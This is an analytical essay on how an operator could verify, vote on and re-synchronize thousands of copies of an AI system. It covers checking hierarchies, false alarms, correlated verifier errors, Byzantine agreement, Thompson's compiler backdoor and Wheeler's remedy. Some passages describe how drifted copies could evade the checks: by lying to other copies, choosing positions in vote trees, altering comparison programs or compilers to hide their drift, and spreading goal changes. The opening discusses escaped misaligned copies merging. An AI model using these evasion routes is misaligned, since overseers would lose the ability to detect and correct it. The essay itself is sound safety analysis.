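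A loyal copy might also have to refuse such a deal. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change how it works seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. A copy that still accepted its operator's corrections could not hand its resources to a successor that would reject those corrections. Copies of a misaligned AI that had already escaped human control would not face this obstacle.

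B might accept a full reset if the other copies promised to devote some resources to its new goal. If B cares about that goal and not about its own survival, it can benefit from the deal without continuing to exist. But the reset would remove the one copy that wanted the promise kept, so B would have a reason to demand that the others irrevocably commit the resources first.

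## Errors and costs when many copies check one another

An operator with a thousand copies has to decide which copies check which others, what to do when a check raises an alarm, and how often to bring the copies back into agreement. A test that works well on one suspect copy can work badly on a large population, because even a small error rate produces many errors when there are many checks, and copies with a common origin tend to make the same errors.

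### Which copies check which

A thousand copies make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If comparing two copies' behaviour takes an hour and occupies both, comparing every pair would take 999 hours of each copy's time, or almost six weeks. Comparing each copy with one reference, such as a copy freshly loaded from a tested checkpoint, takes only 1,000 checks. The operator can run these checks at the same time by duplicating the reference.

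Comparing every pair of copies can reveal a drifted one without anyone knowing in advance which copies are sound. If one copy has drifted, it disagrees with all 999 others, while each of them disagrees only with it. If the copies are instead compared with a single reference and that reference has drifted, all 1,000 healthy copies will appear to have drifted, and an automatic repair would give them all the reference's fault.

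A hierarchy can spread the work of checking among many copies. Forethought suggests hierarchies of supervision, in which more reliable systems keep checking systems that have learned more. For 1,000 working copies, 100 supervisors could each check ten copies, ten senior supervisors could each check ten supervisors, and one copy at the top could check the ten seniors. If the goals of a lowest-level supervisor drifted, ten copies could go unchecked. Drift in the top copy could do more damage if that copy also repaired the ones below it, because its fault could spread to all 1,000 working copies.

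A check that allows small differences between copies also lets those differences add up. In the table, *d* is the largest distance that a check allows between two copies.

| Arrangement | Checks | Most checks involving one verifier | Greatest distance between two working copies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 499,500 | 999 | d |
| One reference | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2d |
| Tree with groups of ten | 1,110 | 11 | 6d |

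Hashes avoid this problem because they must match exactly. If copy A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so 999 comparisons are enough to show that 1,000 files are identical.

Collecting votes through a tree of copies can also distort the result. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) compared ways of collecting nine yes-or-no votes. In one method, three branch leads each collect three votes and report only the majority. If two branches have two yes votes each and the third has none, the answer is yes, although five of the nine voted no. This method disagreed with a direct count for 54 of the 512 possible sets of votes. When each voter had an independent 20% chance of error, the final answer was wrong 3.02% of the time, compared with 1.96% for a direct count. If the leads report the number of yes votes instead, the result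 always matches a direct count, and the copy at the top still receives three messages rather than nine.

The distortion gets worse in deeper trees. With three branches at every level, 8 of 27 votes can decide the result of a three-level tree, and 64 of 729, less than 9%, can decide a six-level one. Drifted copies could control the larger tree with that small a share if they could choose their places in it. Having the leads report vote counts prevents this, provided they report them honestly.

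### False alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a million copies have drifted, and a test catches 95% of the drifted copies and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Drifted | Not drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 8.7% of the 10,940 flagged copies have drifted. If the operator reset them all, it would discard the learning of more than ten healthy copies for every drifted one it repaired.

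The operator could give the flagged copies a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, about 903 drifted copies and 100 healthy ones will fail again, so 90% of the copies that fail both tests will have drifted. However, the number of missed drifted copies will rise from 50 to about 98. The operator could instead give both tests to every copy and act on any copy that failed either one. That would miss only two or three drifted copies but produce about 19,880 false alarms.

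The second test helps much less if both tests make the same mistakes, and not at all if they share all their errors. For example, both might flag copies that work on shipping contracts because of their unusual vocabulary. If half of the first test's false alarms have a shared cause like this, those 4,995 healthy copies will all fail again, along with about 50 of the others. Only about 15% of the copies that fail both tests will then have drifted.

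An operator can sometimes tell that some copies have drifted before it knows which ones. If none had drifted, the test would flag about 10,000 of the million copies, and chance would rarely change that total by more than 300. A total of 10,940 would be strong evidence of drift. But the operator would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, because a rise from 1% to 1.1% would add 1,000 flags even if no copies had drifted.

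### Majority votes

Suppose three verifiers examine the same copy, and each has a 1% chance of giving the wrong answer. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

This is the same calculation as for stored data, and it too depends on faults being independent. If all three verifiers share a fault, they are wrong together, and the error rate stays at 1%. Forethought also proposes majority votes among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, but only to remove drift that is effectively random.

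Verifiers that are only partly independent give less protection than one might expect. Suppose each verifier is wrong in 1% of cases, and half of those errors come from a fault that makes all the verifiers wrong on the same cases. A majority vote of three is then wrong about 0.51% of the time, and adding more verifiers with the same fault cannot bring the rate below 0.5%.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a more general formula. If each of *N* verifiers is right with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two being right is ρ, then the fraction that are right has a variance of

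p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

By this measure, N verifiers are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. A thousand verifiers are equivalent to about ten independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution or a program was correct, and whether an answer was true. When one model was sampled repeatedly, the correlation between its errors had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority of three samples barely improved its decisions. Between pairs of open-weight models from different families, the average error correlation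 was about 0.6.

These figures describe a hidden tendency to err, which Li and Hai infer from the votes, so they can't go directly into the variance formula. Li and Hai derive a separate formula for the error that remains however many verifiers vote:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here *p* is each verifier's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each verifier is right 99% of the time, the error is 0.13% with a correlation of 0.6 and 0.56% with a correlation of 0.84. An unlimited number of verifiers from different families would therefore do worse than three independent ones. The formula assumes all the verifiers are equally accurate and equally correlated, and the measurements come from judgements about facts and code, not about goals. Copies with different contexts might also make more varied mistakes than one model answering the same question several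 times.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. The evidence on model families is mixed. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on errors in accepting bad cases after adjusting for ability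 and task type. An operator would do better to measure how often its verifiers fail together than to assume that different brands make independent errors.

The operator can also change how many votes it requires to reset a copy. If resetting a healthy copy does little harm and missing a drifted one could be disastrous, one vote out of three might be enough. Li and Hai measured the average loss with each kind of error weighted by its severity. Choosing the threshold to suit those weights reduced the loss from 60.25 under simple majority to 52.50, and also taking the correlations into account reduced it to 50.77.

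If a shared fault is severe enough, a unanimous vote is more suspect than a close one. In Krishnamaneni's main model, nine voters are each wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but in 10% of cases a shared failure makes each of them wrong 80% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 11.57% of all cases. Having a verifier with a 2% error rate recheck the closest quarter or so of the votes reduces the error to 7.93%.

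But if the shared failure makes each voter wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. Rechecking close votes then leaves an error rate of 9.98%, compared with 9.41% from rechecking the same number of votes at random. Rechecking unanimous votes first lowers the error rate to 6.73%.

These results depend on having an extra verifier that the shared failure doesn't affect. In the main model, if the extra verifier is always wrong during a shared failure, rechecking every vote increases the error slightly, from 11.57% to 11.80%. This could happen if an operator asked one more copy of the same system to review its verifiers' decisions.

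### Agreement when some copies lie

Voting works only if every copy counts the same votes. But a drifted copy could tell some copies that it supports a reset and others that it opposes one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, using a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors.

Suppose copy A tells copies B and C which checkpoint to restore. A tells B to restore Monday's, but C tells B that A said Tuesday's. Either C is lying or A gave them different orders, and B can't tell which. B has to follow A's order if A is honest, so it must follow A's order whenever the two reports conflict. C must follow A for the same reason. If A is dishonest, it can therefore make B restore Monday's checkpoint and C restore Tuesday's.

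Adding a fourth copy, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each follows the majority of the three reports it has. If only C lies, B and D each have two reports of the true order and one false report. If only A lies, B, C and D end up with the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

In general, if copies can deny or misreport what others told them, tolerating *f* faulty copies takes at least 3*f* + 1 copies. A group of 1,000 can therefore tolerate up to 333. Lamport and colleagues' original method needs up to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) … (*n* − *f* − 1) messages for *n* copies. Ten copies, three of them faulty, would need up to 3,024 messages, while 1,000 copies, two of them faulty, would need up to almost a billion. They note that combining messages would reduce the number. An operator could also leave such decisions to a small committee.

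If signatures can't be forged, the honest copies can reach agreement however many of the others are dishonest, because one copy can no longer misreport what another said. But copies begin with the same weights and may share memory, and a signing key stored in either place would let any copy sign as any other. Each copy therefore needs a key that the others can't read.

All of these methods secure agreement, but the copies may agree on something wrong. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty input device that supplies meaningless values. Their solution can guarantee only that every working processor uses the same value. Similarly, if an honest copy has unknowingly drifted and sends out a checkpoint, every copy will install that checkpoint. Their solution also counts a copy as loyal if it follows the rules for exchanging messages, whatever its goals are.

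### A tool that hides its own fault

Even independent copies could make the same mistake if they all used the same faulty tool. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described such a fault in a compiler, a program that translates source code into a binary that a computer can run. He altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, the compiled program would also accept a password he knew. He then added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler.

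After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered binary would produce another altered binary. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, which the group could have used to inspect the binary.

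If copies wrote and maintained the software that checked them, a drifted copy could alter the comparison program to report a match for every copy with the same drift. It could also alter the compiler to put this fault back after each update. Restoring a clean checkpoint wouldn't help if the loading program changed the weights as it loaded them.

Wheeler's remedy, which he credits to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer, needs a second compiler that somebody made independently. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, *s* its source code and T the independent compiler:

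1. Compile *s* with T to produce a new compiler, B₁.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with B₁, to produce B₂.
3. Check whether B₂ and A are identical, bit for bit.

B₁ will usually be a different file from A, because T translates programs differently. But if T has translated *s* correctly, B₁ does what the source code specifies, so it should produce the same output as an untampered A. If B₂ and A are identical, the source code describes A accurately, and anyone can find hidden behaviour by reading it. Before starting, Wheeler also has A compile its own source to check that it can reproduce itself. If it can't, a later mismatch may have a harmless cause.

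Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), explains that the independent compiler may contain many bugs, or even malicious code, as long as they don't affect the compilation of the source code *s*. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to put compatible faults in both compilers. Other people can also repeat the check with their own compilers. Wheeler considers such independent checks better than relying on one trusted organisation to compile everything, because that organisation would become the best point of attack. The same objection applies to checking every copy of an AI system against a single reference copy.

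The remedy works because correct compilation can produce exactly the same file each time. Training is less predictable. Two independently written training programs could start from the same checkpoint and data but round numbers differently. Such rounding differences were already a problem for Seddik and colleagues' method for auditing training steps. Two models trained from different starting weights would not match at all, even if they behaved alike.

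A verifier would then have to decide whether two different programs always behave the same way. Wheeler notes in his dissertation that no procedure can do this for all programs. If one existed, two programs could each use it to compare themselves, then behave differently if it found them equivalent and identically if it did not. Double-compiling is therefore better suited to the ordinary software around the copies, such as programs that calculate hashes, load weights and run tests.

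### What independence copies can have

Copies of one system can't be fully independent, but an operator can arrange for some of their checks to have different weaknesses.

| What differs between the checks | Faults this could reveal | Faults likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A misleading message that only some copies have read | Anything wrong with the shared weights |
| Age of the checkpoint | Changes from later training | Faults from before the older checkpoint |
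| Method, such as hashes and behavioural tests | Changes that one method can't detect | An error in the reference that both methods use |
| Developer of the verifier | Faults peculiar to one system's training | Mistakes common to most models |

A model from another developer is a more independent checker than another copy, but it is less able to inspect a copy's internals, because comparing activations and attaching adapters work best on closely related models. It may also understand the original goal less well. An operator could use related copies to find differences, and unrelated models or people to judge what the differences mean.

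An AI system that had escaped human control would have fewer options for finding a verifier. It could keep old checkpoints, use models that other developers had released, or train a new model from different starting weights. But a verifier with a separate origin might not share the AI's goal, so the AI would have to check the verifier's goal too.

Verifiers can also acquire a fault from the copy they examine, for example by reading an argument that changed its goals. Forethought suggests that if the copy's internals were readable enough, a supervisor could monitor only the parts likely to reveal a change of goals, without seeing the information that caused it. Many verifiers could also each analyse a small part of the copy, so that none of them had to read the whole argument.

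### The cost of sending weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes before compression. Sending the weights over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. Sending a set to each of 1,000 copies would transfer 2 petabytes. The total could be much smaller in practice, because many copies can run from one loaded set of weights.

RadixArk measured how long it takes to send new weights from the machines that train a model to those that run it. It used 32 servers in each group for Kimi K2, which has one trillion weights, and 16 in each group for GLM-5.

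| Model | Weights | Broadcasting everything to every receiver | Several senders, each sending only what its receivers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 53.28 seconds | 7.23 seconds |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 58.30 seconds | 8.48 seconds |

If the copies stopped work for an hourly update of Kimi K2, the slower method would take up 1.5% of their time and the faster one 0.2%. An hour-long behavioural test of each copy would take about 500 times as long as the faster transfer, so inspection within a data centre could be much slower than moving the weights. The measurements don't cover transfers between distant data centres, where connections may be slower. On a single server, the faster of these two methods was up to about 70% slower than broadcasting.

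RadixArk's system can send only the changed bytes, through storage that both groups can reach. The copies keep working while the update arrives and pause only to load it. By default, each update records which bits to flip, so applying it twice would flip them back and undo the repair. Recording the new values instead takes more space, but applying them twice does no harm. Either way, sending only the changes saves little unless the versions are similar, and copies that have trained separately for a year might differ in most of their bytes.

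Network traffic also depends on the kind of repair. A reset needs none if every site stores the checkpoint. Merging a thousand changed copies means collecting 2 petabytes of weights before sending the result back out. With a tree, each group of ten can add its weights together and pass on the total, so the top receives ten sets of weights instead of 1,000. As with votes, each group should also report how many copies its total includes, or the final average may be wrong.

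The operator also has to deal with unfinished work. By default, RadixArk's system rolls back an unfinished request and resumes it with the new weights. It also records the oldest version of the weights that produced any part of a result, and can discard results that are too far out of date. After repairing a diverged copy, an operator could use a similar record to find work the copy did with its changed weights.

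### How often to synchronize

As with resets, the best interval balances the harm from drift against lost working time. Suppose each re-synchronization costs a copy *c* hours of useful work, including relearning, and a copy has a small chance *r* of drifting in any hour. Suppose also that an hour of a drifted copy's work does as much harm as *h* hours of normal work does good. With *T* hours between synchronizations, the average cost per hour is about

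c/T + rhT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(2c / (rh))

If *c* is half an hour and *r* is 1 in 10,000, the best interval is 100 hours when *h* = 1 and 10 hours when *h* = 100. A faster network reduces only the transfer part of *c*, so it will hardly change the best interval if relearning accounts for most of *c*.

The formula assumes that copies drift separately, but drift can spread through shared notes, or through subliminal learning when copies train on one another's work. Suppose one copy among 1,000 has drifted, and the number of drifted copies doubles every ten hours. After about 84 hours, drift would affect more than a third of the copies, too many for Byzantine agreement with unsigned messages. After 90 hours, it would affect more than half, enough to win a majority vote. Synchronizing every 20 hours would stop it at about four copies, as long as the repair also removed whatever was spreading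 it. Nobody has measured how fast a changed goal would spread among working copies, so an operator can't yet calculate how soon they must be synchronized.

Distance can also rule out frequent synchronization. Forethought notes that the speed of light would limit communication between stars. A copy four light years away would wait at least eight years between sending its test results and receiving a repair. It would need its own reference and verifiers, which could also drift in the meantime.

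Fast synchronization is dangerous if the new reference is faulty, because every copy could have the fault within seconds. An operator could update a small group first and keep the rest on the previous version until that group had passed its tests. The copies' weights would then differ on purpose for a while, so any hash check would need a record of which version each copy should be running.
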